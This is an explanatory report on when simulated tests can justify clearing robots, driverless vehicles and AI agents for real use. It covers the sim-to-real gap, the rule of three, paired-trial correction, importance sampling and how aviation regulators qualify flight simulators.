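# Clearing Robots, Vehicles and AI Agents for Real Use on Simulated Evidence

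## What does clearing a machine on simulated tests involve?

A regulator, developer or operator clears a robot, driverless vehicle or AI agent by allowing it to act in the real world under stated conditions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by operating software. Much of the evidence for clearance comes from simulation, meaning tests in which a model replaces some part of the real setting, such as the physics, sensors, people or software.

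In a hypothetical case, a warehouse operator must decide whether a humanoid robot can carry bins on the same floor as staff after doing the job 10,000 times in simulation without a failure. This kind of decision is already a practical one. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5, a legged robot that the Oregon company Agility Robotics built to work near people without barriers. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, so those hours are poor evidence about what happens when a person steps into the robot's path. The operator also has no finished standard to rely on. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for robots that must keep their balance, as work in progress.

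The 10,000 successes took place on a simulated floor, and any people on it were simulated too. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real setting. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways this gap can make a verdict wrong. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that never occur in reality, and engineers then spend their time on faults in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous when clearing a machine, but a team that has investigated many false alarms may start to dismiss real failures.

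### Why test in simulation at all?

Real trials are slow. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies test a policy (the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next action) in only 20 to 40 real trials, because someone often has to reset the scene and record the outcome each time. Road vehicles need far more testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a software change can require new evidence.

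Some tests are also too dangerous to run many times with real machines. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) examined what a two-armed robot would do when told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, or to grab a block quickly with a human hand close by. Simulation lets a team create such scenes at will, including ones that a real robot would meet only once in years. The team can also replay the same near miss with one thing changed, which is impossible on a real road. However, some simulators give different results on identical runs, which removes part of this advantage.

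### What each kind of simulator replaces

The word "simulator" covers set-ups that have little in common.

| Kind | What it replaces | What stays real |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Bodies, forces, contact and usually camera images | The control software |
| Hardware or vehicle in the loop | The surroundings and some or all sensor inputs | A physical part, or the whole vehicle |
| Replay of recorded data | The effect of the system's actions on the scene | Sensor data from a past drive |
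| Learned video model | Everything the cameras see, and the physics behind it | The policy, and often the opening image |
| Language model as user or tool | The customer, colleague or software service | The agent |
| Sandbox with real software | Live data, other users and outside consequences | The agent and the programs it operates |

A physics engine uses equations to compute how bodies move, slide and collide in small time steps. Its errors tend to be in how surfaces and lighting look, how it models contact, and quantities such as friction that somebody has to measure or guess. Liquids and soft objects are even harder to simulate.

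Engineers can replace parts of a simulation with physical ones. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a vehicle's real onboard computer receives simulated inputs; in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car reacts to traffic that is partly or wholly virtual. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which parts are real, so they go through six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the steering and braking, and the computer with its driving software. The same check is useful for any simulated result, because a real car on a test track adds no evidence about how pedestrians behave if the pedestrians are virtual.

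Replay uses real images, but in plain replay the recording continues unchanged even if the vehicle brakes. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the system encounters next. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes driving simulators that fall between the two, starting from recordings and constructing the view from the vehicle's new position when it leaves the recorded path. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in which a driving planner runs inside a generated video world and makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds. The other road users in that test still follow their recorded paths, so if the planner cuts in front of a car, that car will not brake as a human driver might.

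Learned video models predict what cameras will show without using equations of motion. Choromanski and colleagues trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, further on robot data and used it to predict the views from four cameras after each planned movement. The policy then chose its next movement based on the predicted images. Testers can create a new scene by editing a picture, whereas matching a physics engine to the look of a real scene can take months. But nothing in such a model rules out impossible events, and in one run an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Those runs lasted eight seconds. In longer runs, errors can compound and bias the test scores, according to *RoboWorld* (2026).

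In tests of AI agents, the simulated part is often a person. A developer testing a customer-service agent can instruct a second language model to play a traveller who wants a refund, and a third to make up the booking system's replies. Such conversations cost little to run, but the simulated traveller may be more patient than real travellers and make clearer requests. In a sandbox, the agent runs commands on a real operating system or a working copy of a web shop, isolated so that the effects should stay inside.

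### Training in a simulator and judging by it

Developers use simulators both to train systems and to test them. A simulator used for training can be wrong in many ways as long as the resulting policy works on the real machine, but an error in one used for testing directly affects the decision whether to clear the machine. Using the same simulator for both can cause problems. For example, a policy trained on a simulated floor with slightly too much grip may come to depend on that grip, and it will score better for doing so when tested on the same floor.

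One precaution is to test the machine in a second simulator. NVIDIA's *Scaling Humanoid Robot Intelligence for Enterprise Applications*, a vendor's page, describes how Agility runs Digit's controller in a second physics engine, where differences in contact physics expose unusual failures. NVIDIA presents this as proof that the controller does not depend on a single simulator. The test can be good evidence of that, but it may not reveal errors that both engines share.

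Picking versions of a policy by their simulated score has a similar effect to training on that score, but works more slowly. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn higher simulated scores into better real-world performance. Its remedy is to generate many varied scenes, so that a policy cannot easily fit itself to the test. How the policies were trained also matters when judging whether a simulator agrees with reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) finds strong correlations between simulated and real scores for four types of policy, all trained on real-world data. That result may not hold for policies trained in the simulator.

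### Verification, validation, credibility and context of use

Engineers had to decide when to trust a simulation long before there were learned policies, and they have a vocabulary for it. The definitions below follow FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. (Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" in other senses.)

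The FDA's procedure starts with a question about the real world that is narrower than "is the device safe?". For the warehouse robot, the question might be whether it will stop, while carrying a full bin, before it touches a person who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead.

**Context of use** is the role and scope of the model in answering that question. Suppose the simulator computes stopping distances for thousands of combinations of speed, load and floor, and the operator tries the twenty worst on the real robot with a dummy. Dropping the dummy tests would change the context of use, even with the same simulator, because a wrong prediction would go unchecked.

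**Verification** means checking whether the software solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is. An engineer can do this without a robot, for example by halving the time step and seeing whether the computed stopping distance changes.

**Validation** means checking whether the model represents the real world accurately. This requires the robot, because somebody has to measure real stops and compare them with the simulated ones. The measurements must be ones that engineers did not use to tune the model. If they adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated stops matched ten real ones, agreement with those ten shows only that the adjustment worked.

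**Credibility** is trust in the model's predictions for a particular use, based on all the available evidence. One question in ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, is whether the validation conditions are close enough to the actual conditions. Validating a model against stops on dry concrete, for example, would give little support to its predictions for a wet loading dock. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, add that a test does not always need more realism. A test of a vehicle's sensing requires an accurate visual and physical environment, while a test of its planning may need only crude graphics and a careful model of traffic. They also count the skills of the people involved and the traceability of models and results towards credibility, since a close match with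 reality is of little use if nobody knows which version of the simulator produced it.

Some of these terms fit the newer simulators better than others. A video model has no governing equations to verify it against, and the FDA's guidance excludes purely data-driven models, so nearly all the evidence for such a simulator must come from validation. *Beyond the Benchmark* reports two checks of this kind. The recorded human driving completed all 90 test events in its simulator, and when the planner received generated images in place of the real ones, its decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. These checks are good evidence that the simulator does not cause failures by itself, but weaker evidence about what happens once the planner leaves the recorded path, because there are no real images there to compare with.

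### Ranking, rate and absence

The amount of validation needed depends on the claim the result has to support. The claim may be that system A is better than system B, that the system fails about x% of the time, or that a certain failure will not occur.

A ranking asks least of the simulator. Write each simulated score *s* as the real score *r* plus an error *e*. Then

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) − (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>)

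and any error that affects both systems equally cancels out. *GSWorld* (2025) compares two robot policies on four tasks. The simulated success rates were too low in every case, by between 6 and 20 percentage points, yet wherever the policies differed in reality the simulator had them in the right order. Choromanski and colleagues found much the same with eight versions of a policy: the order was accurate and the predicted success rates were too low. The cancelling breaks down if the simulator favours one of the systems, as it might if A had trained in it and B had not.

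For a rate nothing cancels, and the size of the error has to come from somewhere. Badithela and colleagues obtain it from paired trials, in which the same policy starts from matching conditions in simulation and in reality. In its simplest form their estimate is

real rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of a large set of simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 94% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The correction is therefore −14 points, which lowers the estimate from 95% to 81%. Running more simulations makes the 95% more precise but not the correction, which still rests on 50 real trials. The savings are therefore modest. In experiments with this method, simulation cut the real trials needed by a little over 20 to 25%, and it gave no benefit when simulation and reality differed too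 much.

A simulation can also get the success rate roughly right while the robot behaves differently in it than in reality. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot that had to set a bowl and a spoon on a table succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation. It picked up the spoon on the first try in reality but needed about ten tries in simulation. The extra tries may not matter to someone who only wants the table set, but they could matter to a person standing within reach of the arm.

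The hardest claim to support with simulation is that a failure will not happen, because the simulator must contain every cause that could bring it about. If nobody modelled oil on the floor, the robot will not slip on it, however many times the simulation runs. Accurate average success rates do not help much, since a simulator can predict them well and still lack the one mechanism that injures somebody. Even with a perfect simulator, a run of passes only puts a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. A simulated failure, unlike a pass, gives engineers something specific to check. In Choromanski and colleagues' simulator, the robot touched a human hand beside a block and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors, and it did both again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. These examples do not show how many unsafe acts the simulator missed.

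The warehouse operator's 10,000 successes could help it choose between two versions of the robot and, with paired trials, estimate how often the robot drops a bin. But the operator needs to know whether the robot will hurt someone, and the measure of success at carrying bins may not even have recorded contact with people. A separate safety controller could reduce what the operator has to show through simulation. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes one on Digit 5 that makes the robot move around a person, stop or sit down if someone gets too close. If that controller works whatever the learned policy is doing, the operator no longer has to show that the policy never heads for a person, only that the robot detects people and responds in time. This is still hard to show because detection depends on sensors and AI software, but the operator can measure it on the real floor with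 a dummy and use simulation to pick the cases worth measuring.

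## What can simulated passes prove about the real failure rate?

The upper limit that a run of passes puts on a failure rate is easy to compute. Suppose the warehouse robot fails on a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance that it passes all *N* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

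(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05

*N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is close when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the **rule of three**. After *N* passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The operator's 10,000 clean runs therefore put the robot's failure rate in simulation below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a robot that carries 1,000 bins a day could still fail every three or four days.

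The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has had a complication yet. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety staff also apply it to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. Applying it to subgroups of runs is useful for the robot too. If a simulated person stepped into its path in only 200 of the 10,000 runs, the bound for those encounters is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifty times the overall bound.

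The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If the 10,000 runs are 100 scenes repeated 100 times each, in a simulator that gives the same result every time, then *N* is 100 and the bound is 3%.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, a judgement about which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express no knowledge can give conflicting results. For example, after 10,000 passes and no failures, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that.

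The paper also warns that cautious bounds can give misleading results in later calculations. Suppose the operator compares a new robot that has passed 300 trials with an old one that dropped five bins in 1,000. The new robot's failure rate has an upper bound of 1%, while the old one's is estimated at 0.5%. Treating the bound as the new robot's failure rate would favour the old robot, even though the new one may well be better and has a higher figure only because its test was shorter.

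### How many real miles would it take?

For rare failures the rule demands a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the rule of three before the approximation:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

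More common failures are much easier to bound. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

These figures are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock find that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, the test would have to cover 11 billion miles. If they are 5% safer, it would have to cover 215 billion.

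The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay constant, as Lorenzo Strigini notes while defending the RAND conclusion (quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones, 2025). Strictly, then, each software update restarts the count of test miles. A developer can argue that most of the old miles still count, but the formula can't show this, so the argument has to rest on knowledge of what the update changed.

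Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish before release that driverless vehicles are safe enough. They list simulation among the methods that could supplement it, but expect uncertainty to remain whatever the method. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it could be impossible to judge the vehicles' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

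### Why more simulated runs do not fix the simulator

A computer can simulate 275 million miles of driving far sooner than 100 cars can drive that distance. But the rule of three then bounds the failure rate in the simulator, which differs from the real rate by the simulator's average error, or bias. An estimate of the simulated rate *p* from *N* runs has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Running 100 times as many simulations makes the standard error ten times smaller but does not change the bias.

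Suppose the robot completes a million simulated runs without a failure. Its simulated failure rate is then below about 3 in a million. Suppose also that the simulator has no oil on its floor, but in real use the robot slips on oil and falls once in every 10,000 carries. The real failure rate is then at least 100 in a million, which is 33 times the bound. Another nine million clean runs would lower the bound to 0.3 in a million, and the real rate would be at least 333 times that.

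*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the amount of testing. A simulator without oil is like a drug trial that never checked for a particular side effect, and recruiting more patients would not solve that problem.

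Real trials can reveal the missing failure. By the same rule, the operator would need about 30,000 real carries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall on oil. With 100 carries, it would miss the problem 99% of the time. The operator could instead add a margin for the sim-to-real gap to its simulated bound, but it would still need real measurements to set the size of that margin.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

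Paired trials are one source of such measurements. SureSim, a method from Badithela and colleagues, corrects a simulated average by the average difference between the simulated and real results in the pairs. It is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many predictions with a few reliable labels. Astronomers, for instance, can have software classify a huge number of galaxies, have people check a small sample, and use that sample to correct the software's totals. In SureSim, a simulated run is the prediction and a real trial is the label.

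With *n* pairs and a separate set of *N* simulated runs, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

Var(real − simulated)/*n* + Var(simulated)/*N*

Running more simulations shrinks the second term almost to zero but doesn't shrink the first, which depends on the pairs. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(real)/*n*, so simulation helps only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do.

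Consider a robot that succeeds in 70% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, with 100 pairs and 10,000 simulated runs. The 100 real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/100), or about 0.046. The effect of adding the simulation depends on whether the two settings agree about individual trials:

- If every real success is also a simulated success, the pairs disagree only in the 10% of cases where the robot succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. The variance of the difference is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the standard error falls to about 0.030. The operator would need about 230 real trials to do as well without simulation.
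- If real and simulated results are unrelated, the two variances add up to 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, and the standard error rises to about 0.061. The operator could have done as well with 57 real trials and no simulator.

The average scores are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot tell which case it is in by comparing them. Studies that correlate robots' simulated and real scores often compare the averages of whole policies, whereas SureSim needs agreement on individual trials of one policy, which is harder to achieve. Badithela and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to predict the real outcome from a specific starting condition, partly because the same real robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same start.

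### Giving the simulator less weight

The loss in the unrelated case is avoidable. The estimate can include a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the simulator:

estimate = real average on the pairs + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the pairs)

The part in brackets measures whether the paired scenes were easier or harder than usual in simulation. If the robot scored 76% on them in simulation but 80% on the large set, they were probably harder, and the formula moves the real average up. With λ = 1 the formula is the original SureSim estimate, and with λ = 0 it is just the real average.

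When the large set is much bigger than the set of pairs, the best weight λ is close to the covariance of real and simulated results (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the simulated results. If the real and simulated results are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the standard error goes back to 0.046. A poor simulator therefore does no harm with the right weight. In the favourable case, λ is 0.14/0.16, or about 0.88, and the simulator still reduces the standard error to 0.030.

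In practice nobody knows the right weight, and estimating it from the same few pairs can make the confidence intervals unreliable. Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called control variates, on artificial data with a known true average. At the looser confidence levels they tried, its intervals missed the true average more often than they should have as the amount of simulated data grew, because the method relied too heavily on the simulator. Someone with real data couldn't detect this, because they wouldn't know the true average.

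A safer option is to set the weight using a separate batch of pairs, though this uses up some real trials. Badithela and colleagues also offer a safer version of SureSim, which assigns a quarter of its permitted error to an interval from the real trials alone. This limits the damage from a bad simulator without the need to estimate a weight.

### What the SureSim experiments found

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used software to make a 3D model of each object from a single image for the simulator. They also took more than 2,100 other objects from an existing library for the additional simulated runs. The first of two policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose robot model, which they trained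 further on seven objects and told to put a named object into a box. Both policies received partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

Each analysis used 60 pairs. Small changes in starting position can make a grasp succeed or fail, so the researchers simulated 20 slightly different starts for each real one and averaged the results.

| Policy | Average real score | Correlation of paired results | Variance of real results | Variance of (real − simulated) | Real trials saved |
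|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated runs narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For π<sub>0</sub> with four starting positions, about 500 additional runs produced most of the improvement. The researchers then extended the simulated set to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 because the 60 pairs limited how much simulation could narrow it.

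The last row matters most for clearance, because a robot that is nearly ready for clearance will presumably succeed almost every time. With the hardest starting position dropped, the policy in that row almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few remaining failures. The differences between simulation and reality varied twice as much as the real results, so simulation only added noise. This is one experiment, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion. For a robot that succeeds in 99% of real trials, the variance of the real results is 0.0099, so the plain SureSim estimate gains nothing if the simulator disagrees with reality on more than about 1% of trials.

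SureSim also assumes that the pairs and the additional simulated runs come from the same population of situations. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximate this, since no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The warehouse operator could easily break the assumption, for instance by running all the pairs on dry floors and then using them to correct simulated runs on wet floors.

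Pairing also doesn't solve the problem of the missing oil. If falls on oil happen once in 10,000 carries, 100 pairs will almost certainly contain none. Every pair will agree, the correction will be zero, and the estimate will equal the simulator's failure rate. By the rule of three, 100 agreeing pairs show only that cases where the robot passes in simulation but fails in reality are less than 3% of the total. A hundred real trials without a failure would give the same bound without a simulator. So for a robot that has not failed in either setting, even a million simulated runs do not lower the guaranteed bound unless the operator assumes something more about the simulator. For example, the operator could use a prior that counts the simulator's past accuracy in its favor, but would then have to defend that prior.

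### Oversampling dangerous situations

A separate difficulty is that even a perfect simulator spends most of its time on uneventful runs. Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in the test and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its scene is in ordinary use compared with the test:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × sum, over all crashes, of *P*(scene)/*q*(scene)

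where *n* is the number of test runs, *P* is the scene's probability in ordinary traffic and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits 2% of those who do. Seeing about 100 of these crashes would take 50 million ordinary simulated trips. If the simulator makes a pedestrian step out on every second trip, 10,000 trips are enough. To correct for the extra pedestrians, each crash counts as (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000 of a crash, which brings the estimate back to the true rate of 2 per million trips.

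Real traffic is harder to handle because danger usually develops over many small moves by several vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Most of the time, this vehicle follows the same model of ordinary driving as the others, built from large sets of recorded drives. The weight for each run is the product of the probability ratios at every time step. The network is difficult to train because so few time steps have any bearing on a crash. The researchers therefore discarded the rest, which made up more than 99% of the total.

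On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle under test crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 runs, compared with 1.6 in every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. The method needed about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million to reach the same precision, a speed-up of 2,100 times. The speed-up ranged from 940 to 2,300 times across the highway set-ups.

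Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in their abstract. The upper figure comes from tests on two tracks, where a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for direct testing. However, they had simplified the traffic model because even the accelerated method would otherwise have required around 10,000 laps. The figure of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 is therefore a better guide to the method's speed-up with detailed traffic. The Lincoln also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests provide little evidence of whether it would have detected them with its own sensors.

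Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as tests in their model of ordinary traffic. Their accuracy for real roads depends on *P*, the modelled frequencies. If pedestrians in the earlier example actually step out once in 2,000 trips, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and further runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Badithela and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier work of this kind on self-driving cars. The traffic model also has to include the situation being tested. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and suggest that others could add weather and other conditions with enough data.

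The choice of test scenes can also introduce error. The formula is unbiased only if every scene that could lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. When Feng and colleagues trained their network only on scenes it was already selecting, the network underestimated the crash rate because it could not learn from crashes it never produced. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that kept including dangerous moves.

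In real trials, it also helps to measure how often a situation arises separately from how well the machine copes with it. The warehouse operator could push a dummy into the robot's path 300 times. If the robot never touches it, the rule of three bounds the chance of contact at about 1% per encounter. If staff step out once in every 1,000 carries, the bound is about 1 contact in 100,000 carries. Establishing that bound without the dummy tests would take 300,000 real carries without contact. The bound covers only this hazard, and it holds only while the dummy tests resemble real encounters and staff step out no more often than the operator counted. They may do so more often once they are used to the robot.

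## When does aviation accept a simulator in place of flight?

An airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of aircraft entirely in a simulator, but a manufacturer must fly the aircraft itself to get it approved. A training simulator copies an aircraft that has already flown, so engineers can check it against recordings of real flights. No such recordings exist for a design that has not flown, so only test flights can show whether a simulator predicted its behavior correctly.

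### How an airliner earns its clearance

The manufacturer starts testing on the ground. Engineers run engines on test stands and bend a wing under loads well beyond any it should meet in service. They connect real hydraulics, control surfaces and flight computers on a rig, which is a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing. Pilots also fly the design in an engineering simulator, where they can try failures too dangerous to try in the air and where engineers can still change the control software cheaply.

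On the first flight, the crew stays well inside the speeds and loads that the aircraft should tolerate. Over the following months, the test team widens the permitted range in steps. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can break a wing or tail within seconds. At each speed, the team shakes the aircraft slightly and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away.

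Damping can drop suddenly as an aircraft approaches flutter, so the team increases speed in small steps and relies on the model only for the next one. Suppose the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 4% at 340. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 420 knots, which suggests that 400 is safe, but the team flies at 360 first and compares the result with the prediction before going faster.

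Much of the evidence for the type certificate, the final approval of the design, still comes from analysis. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains that manufacturers must show compliance "through analysis, test, or both". For systems critical to safe flight, the main evidence is usually a safety assessment. The manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail, classifies each by severity, and shows that the design makes the severe ones sufficiently unlikely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reviews the result.

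Testing continues in a sense after certification, because airlines and manufacturers report failures in service. The FAA can then order inspections, repairs or new procedures for every aircraft of the type.

### Permission that grows with experience

Regulators cleared twin-engined airliners for long flights over oceans in stages. For decades, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, for combinations of aircraft, engine and airline with a good enough record. A central measure for these approvals, known as ETOPS, is how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. The usual limit is about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes.

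Some arithmetic shows why the limit tightens. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine hour, *T* the length of the flight in hours and *t* the time needed to reach an airport on one engine. If the engines fail independently, the chance that one shuts down and the other follows during the diversion is about

2λ*T* × λ*t* = 2λ²*Tt*

For an eight-hour flight with a two-hour diversion, the looser limit gives about 8 double failures per 100 million flights. A three-hour diversion at the same shutdown rate would raise this to 12, and the stricter limit reduces that three-hour figure to about 2. The formula doesn't hold if one cause can stop both engines, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic repeating the same mistake on each, so ETOPS rules also cover maintenance.

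The evidence is quick to collect. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours takes 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown. A hundred twin-engined aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate that in 75 days. They can fly those hours on routes close to airports, because an engine failure 40 minutes from a runway is as informative about reliability as one three hours away, and far less dangerous.

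Boeing obtained 180-minute approval for the 777 in 1995, before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger. In place of service experience, Boeing relied on an intensive programme of tests on real engines and aircraft, not on a simulated service record.

### How a training simulator qualifies

US airlines could once use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to fully replace it. FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) dates the change to 1980, when new rules allowed up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking to be done in simulators. The share allowed depends on the simulator's qualification level.

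Part 60 of the US aviation regulations sets out how a simulator qualifies for that level. The government publishes the current text online in eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). A sponsor, such as an airline or training centre, must give the FAA validation data that includes the manufacturer's flight-test recordings. Engineers repeat the recorded manoeuvres in the simulator and check that its responses stay within a set tolerance of the aircraft's. For example, if the aircraft climbed at 2,000 feet per minute and the tolerance were 5%, the simulator would have to climb at between 1,900 and 2,100 feet per minute.

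Even if a simulator matches the recordings, a pilot qualified on the aircraft must fly every task listed for that level, and the sponsor must confirm that the simulator handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope". The FAA then does its own evaluation. The package can also include predicted data and results from engineering simulators if the FAA accepts them, and the FAA can demand new flight tests if the data are insufficient.

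The resulting approval is narrow. It specifies the aircraft and its configuration, down to the engine model, and lists any untested tasks. A sponsor who wants credit for a further task needs an additional evaluation. This is close to a context of use, except that the regulator writes the context into the permission.

The approval is also easy to lose. The sponsor must repeat the objective tests every year and check the simulator's functions within the 24 hours before use. If a component fails, nobody may use the simulator for manoeuvres that depend on it. A simulator moved to another location, however near, loses its qualification until it passes a new evaluation or the FAA decides that none is needed. The sponsor must tell the FAA when the manufacturer revises its data, so problems discovered in service can lead to changes in the simulator as well as the aircraft.

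Airlines need trained pilots for a new aircraft before its manufacturer has finished collecting flight data. Part 60 allows interim qualification of a simulator based on predicted data, provided that a limited set of flight tests supports the predictions and the manufacturer explains how it made them. The interim qualification normally ends after two years, which sets a deadline for completing the flight data.

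Part 60 deals with an easier problem than the warehouse operator's. The trainee is a real person, and the simulator models only the aircraft and its surroundings, which engineers know well. The operator's simulator has to model the people around the robot as well, and no equivalent of a flight-test recording exists for how staff will behave near it. New airline pilots also make their first passenger flights under supervision.

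### Stall training outside the validated range

Simulators' limits outside normal flight became a practical problem when the FAA required airlines to train pilots in full stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Airlines had mostly taught pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, so simulators had not needed accurate data beyond that point. They could still display a full stall, but only by extrapolating from the data they had. A real aircraft may roll sharply or respond sluggishly in a stall, so a pilot trained on a gentler simulation could learn the wrong reactions.

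FAA's *Air Carrier Training* dates the training rule to November 2013 and the matching simulator standards to March 2016. Those standards, in FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), introduced technical requirements for the new tasks. Older simulators could keep their existing approval for ordinary training but needed a further evaluation to receive credit for the new tasks.

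The extension was limited to specific maneuvers and conditions. FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated edition of the rules, lists separate evaluations for full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. A simulator that reproduces a stall well may still model ice on the wings poorly.

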